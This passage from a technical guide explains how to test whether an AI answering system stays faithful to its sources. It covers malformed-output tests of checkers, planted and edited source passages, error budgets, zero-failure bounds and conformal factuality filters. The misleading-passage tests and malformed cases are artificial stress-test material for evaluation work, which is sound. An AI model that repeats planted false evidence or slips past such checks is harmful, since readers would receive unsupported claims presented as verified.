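3. Find every path by which model text reaches the reader. Chart captions, suggested follow-up questions, error messages and email summaries may all contain some. A system may also show text on screen before the check has finished, or switch to a backup model when it is busy. To find these paths, the tester can replace the model with a small program that always returns an odd string, such as "QX-4471", and then try every feature. Wherever the string appears, model text reaches the reader unchecked.
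4. Attack the mechanical checks with malformed cases. The same stand-in program can send outputs that a good model would almost never write. A single case that gets through refutes a guarantee by construction.
5. Measure the steps that depend on meaning, such as retrieval and translation, on real questions whose answers come from people who know the source.

For step 4, the tester might start with these cases:

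| Malformed case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A pointer to a table row for Asia | The system withholds the sentence |
| The word "fourteen" in place of a pointer | The system rejects the number or shows it as unverified |
| A typed tick beside an unchecked number | The display removes the tick |
| A quotation without the word "not" | The system rejects the quotation |
| A record that stops at the token limit | The system reports an incomplete output |
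| A table that changes after the query runs | The system runs the query again or reports the change |

The tester should also send correct outputs, since a checker that rejects everything would survive this attack.

The measurements in step 5 can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on three-part questions, with reference texts that covered only some of the parts. When Haiku judged its own answers to the covered parts, it found an unsupported claim in 25% of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 56% of the same answers. Haiku scored higher overall than Llama when Haiku was the judge, but there was no clear difference between them when Sonnet was.

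Human labels were not fully reliable either. In one round, Mohammadi and the judge disagreed on 12 of 30 parts, and Mohammadi turned out to be wrong on five of them. The hardest cases were answers that made a slightly stronger claim than the source, such as a flat "no" where the text stated that many job sites prohibit bots. A tester should therefore label a sample by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and report results from at least two judges.

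### Three edits to the source

A model may be able to answer a question without the source, so a tester learns more by editing the source and asking again. For example, the tester could ask for a company's 2025 UK revenue, change that figure in the source, and repeat the question.

| Edit | Expected result | What the unedited run rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the UK figure from 14 to 17 million | The answer changes to 17 million | The system could not find the figure in the first place |
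| Delete the UK figure | The system replies that the source doesn't give it | The system abstains on all such questions |
| Add a passage about a competitor's UK revenue of 19 million | The answer stays at 14 million | The answer was already wrong |

The tester has to edit every copy of the fact. The annual report also gives UK revenue as 14 million, so if only the table changes, the system should report a conflict. The new value should appear nowhere else in the source, or the tester can't tell where the system found it.

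Editing the stored documents tests the whole system, including its search, while editing the passages after the search has returned them tests only how the model uses them. As *FIDES* (2026) points out, if the model is given the edited passage and ignores the edit, the search can't be the cause.

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, made both kinds of edit. They kept only questions that the model consistently got wrong without documents and right with them, over ten attempts. This filter removed questions that the model could answer from memory and gave each edit a correct answer to compare against. They then applied up to 19 edits to each of 1,500 questions. The system broke the expected pattern in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases on average, depending on the question set and the kind of edit. In one case, moving the boundaries between passages without changing the text changed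 the system's answer about a runner's main obstacle from an ankle sprain to a full-time job.

The rate reached 27.6% when they inserted a passage that contradicted the right answer. This test is harder to interpret than one that replaces a value, because the original fact may still be in the source, and a system that repeats it is not clearly unfaithful.

The expected result also depends on the property being tested. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models that were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most 3% of questions. When the answer in the passage was replaced with a false one, such as changing a song's singer from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers gave the false answer.

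Setiawan counts all answers to edited passages as failures, because the study tests whether models notice misleading evidence. In a test of faithfulness to the source, the planted name is the right answer. The other 37% of answers are failures, as are any abstentions where the edited passage was clear. The tester should write down the expected result before running the test, because the same output could count as either a pass or a failure.

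When evidence is deleted, the system should abstain, but only on the part of the question that the deletion affects. In Mohammadi's test, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the question parts that the reference text didn't cover when the prompt merely supplied the text. After Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the text and say when it didn't cover something, the rate fell to zero. For Llama it fell from 90% to 6%, but Llama then also withheld 7% of the answers that the text did support. Testers can detect this kind of withholding only if they include a control with the evidence in place.

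The scoring method must also not penalize a system for declining to answer. Mohammadi tried the faithfulness score from RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for retrieval systems, on 20 answers. All 20 lost points, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, partly because the score counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

An irrelevant passage added as a test should be on the same topic as the question but not contain the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled long inputs with different proportions of such passages. In one setting, the first tenth of them caused 58% of the loss in accuracy. A tester should add the passage to an input with no other distracting passages, because one more among many may have little effect.

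Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, shows why this test needs a control. Thirty-eight models attempted 60 economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. They got about 54% of the answers wrong with the passage and 41% wrong without it. The passage lowered accuracy by only about 12 percentage points.

A control can even reverse a result. One version of Khan and Bhuyan's planting test used only passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like a serious defect without the control but is actually a decrease.

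The tester should run the edited and unedited versions at about the same time. Mohammadi found a case where a model gave the same result in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later, even with random token sampling turned off.

### An error budget

Measuring each step separately shows where the errors come from. Suppose the tester obtains these invented rates, each measured with correct input from the earlier steps:

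| Step | Success rate | Share of right answers if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 95% | 80.8% |
| Translation into a query | 85% | 90.3% |
| Tool choice | 97% | 79.1% |
| Execution | 100% | 76.8% |
| Verbalisation | 98% | 78.3% |

If errors at different steps are independent and never cancel each other out, the share of right answers is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.97 × 1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.768.

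About 77% of answers are right, even though the executor never makes a mistake. A wrong query would still give the right answer if, for example, it read the wrong cell and that cell happened to contain the right number.

Perfect translation would raise the result by 13.5 percentage points, while perfect retrieval, tool choice and verbalisation together would raise it by 8.2 points, to 85%. Halving the translation errors would add 6.8 points, more than perfect retrieval alone would. The tester should therefore look first at how the system checks its translations, for example whether it asks the user what "Europe" includes.

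In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a confusing question can cause trouble at several steps. With these four error rates, the share of right answers can lie anywhere between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if no two errors fall on the same question, because the rates then add up to 25%, and 85% if all the other errors fall on the 15% of questions that the model mistranslates. The tester should also measure the whole system from question to answer, because the overlap between errors can't be calculated from the separate rates.

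Overlapping errors do more harm when one model checks another. Suppose a second model reviews each query, and the system corrects every error that model finds. If the reviewer finds 80% of translation errors, translation succeeds 97% of the time, and the share of right answers rises to about 88%. If the reviewer makes most of the same errors as the first model and finds only 20% of them, the share of right answers rises to 79%. Rasheed and colleagues describe this problem in research agents, where the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer.

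### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the system answers 300 test questions without a single unfaithful answer. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A test with no failures in 300 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would be free of failures. For n trials without a failure, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

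A stricter confidence level requires many more cases to establish the same bound. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on clinical decisions, 42 cases without an error gave an upper bound of 21.6% on the error rate. The method certifies several patient groups at once, so the calculation allowed only about a 0.0037% chance that the bound was wrong. At the usual 5%, the same cases would give a bound of about 7%.

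The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions, because a misreading of one question will probably recur in its rewordings. Mohammadi's rate of zero comes from 40 uncovered parts, each sampled five times. The paper gives a 95% interval from zero to zero, but this comes from resampling the same cases, which can't produce failures if the original sample has none. Even if the 40 parts were independent, the upper bound would be about 7%.

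The bound applies only to questions like those in the test. If all 300 were requests for a single figure, the bound would reveal little about how faithfully the system answers questions about growth rates. It also doesn't cover users who are trying to make the system fail. A new model or prompt requires a new test.

For the same reason, the malformed cases in step 4 can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The tester chose them, so they are not a random sample of the model's output. Even if the checker rejects all of them, the guarantee still depends on the logic of the code.

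### Dropping claims to reach a chosen error rate

Conformal factuality offers a statistical guarantee for properties that a program can't check exactly, such as whether the source supports a claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method. A program splits an answer into separate claims, scores how likely each is to be supported, and drops those that score below a threshold. The threshold is set using calibration questions, for which people or a model have already labelled each claim as supported or not.

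For a chosen error rate α, the guarantee is

P(every claim that remains in the new answer is supported) ≥ 1 − α.

It assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Questions drawn at random from the same stream satisfy this assumption. It may fail if the company calibrates the system on questions about Europe and then starts selling in Asia.

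Suppose the company has nine calibration questions and chooses α = 0.2. For each question, the program records the highest score of any unsupported claim in the answer. In order, these scores are

0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.62, 0.81.

With n calibration questions, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62, and the program keeps only claims that score higher.

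Suppose an answer contains three claims: UK revenue was 14 million in 2025 (0.93), it grew by 4 million (0.78), and the new warehouse lifted sales (0.41). The program drops the claim about the warehouse.

The guarantee holds because the highest unsupported score in the new answer is equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the nine calibration scores. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than 0.62, so the program drops every unsupported claim.

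Nine questions are too few for a 95% target. The formula gives position 10, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to drop everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration questions.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the program then has to drop more supported claims. It also counts an empty answer as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how often this happens with a research agent that decides for itself when to search again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave these results on three sets of questions with a 95% target:

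| Question set | Fully supported answers without filtering | Answers with any claims left | Fully supported among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of all outputs met the definition of success, but most of them were empty. Among the non-empty answers, 89.1% were fully supported, below the 95% target. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers all outputs together.

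Part of the loss comes from the small calibration set. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores, so one unsupported claim with a high score can remove every claim from most answers. The same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims, so "supported" here means supported according to that model. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), an earlier study with older models, found a similar pattern, with between 9.7% and 51.4% of answers keeping any claims at the 95% target.

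The guarantee can fail when new answers differ from the calibration data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models. The share of fully supported outputs could then fall below the target, especially for maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

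Selective answering withholds the whole answer instead of single claims. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold for abstaining to limit the error rate among the answers the system gives, so abstentions can't lower that rate by counting as correct answers. According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), such a system needs two scores, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether the question can be answered. In its experiments, a threshold on either score alone could not control both kinds of error without rejecting many good answers.

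### An average guarantee and a guarantee for every output

A conformal guarantee holds on average over questions, so it can hold overall and fail for a particular group. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied a conformal method to heart disease screening, aiming to include the correct result for 90% of people. The method did so for about 99% of those aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those aged 60 or over. Calibrating each group separately brought both to 90%, but the system then referred more of the older people to a clinician.

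The company could see the same pattern if most of its calibration questions asked for single figures and only a few asked for growth rates. Errors on growth rates could then be far more common than the target implies. Calibrating the two types of question separately would help if each type had enough labelled questions.

A pointer's guarantee holds for every number it inserts, even on a question unlike any the company has seen, as long as the code is correct and the table hasn't changed. A conformal filter's guarantee can also cover the words around the number, but it holds only at a chosen rate. With a 95% target, an average of up to 50 in every 1,000 outputs may contain an unsupported claim, and the reader can't tell which ones.
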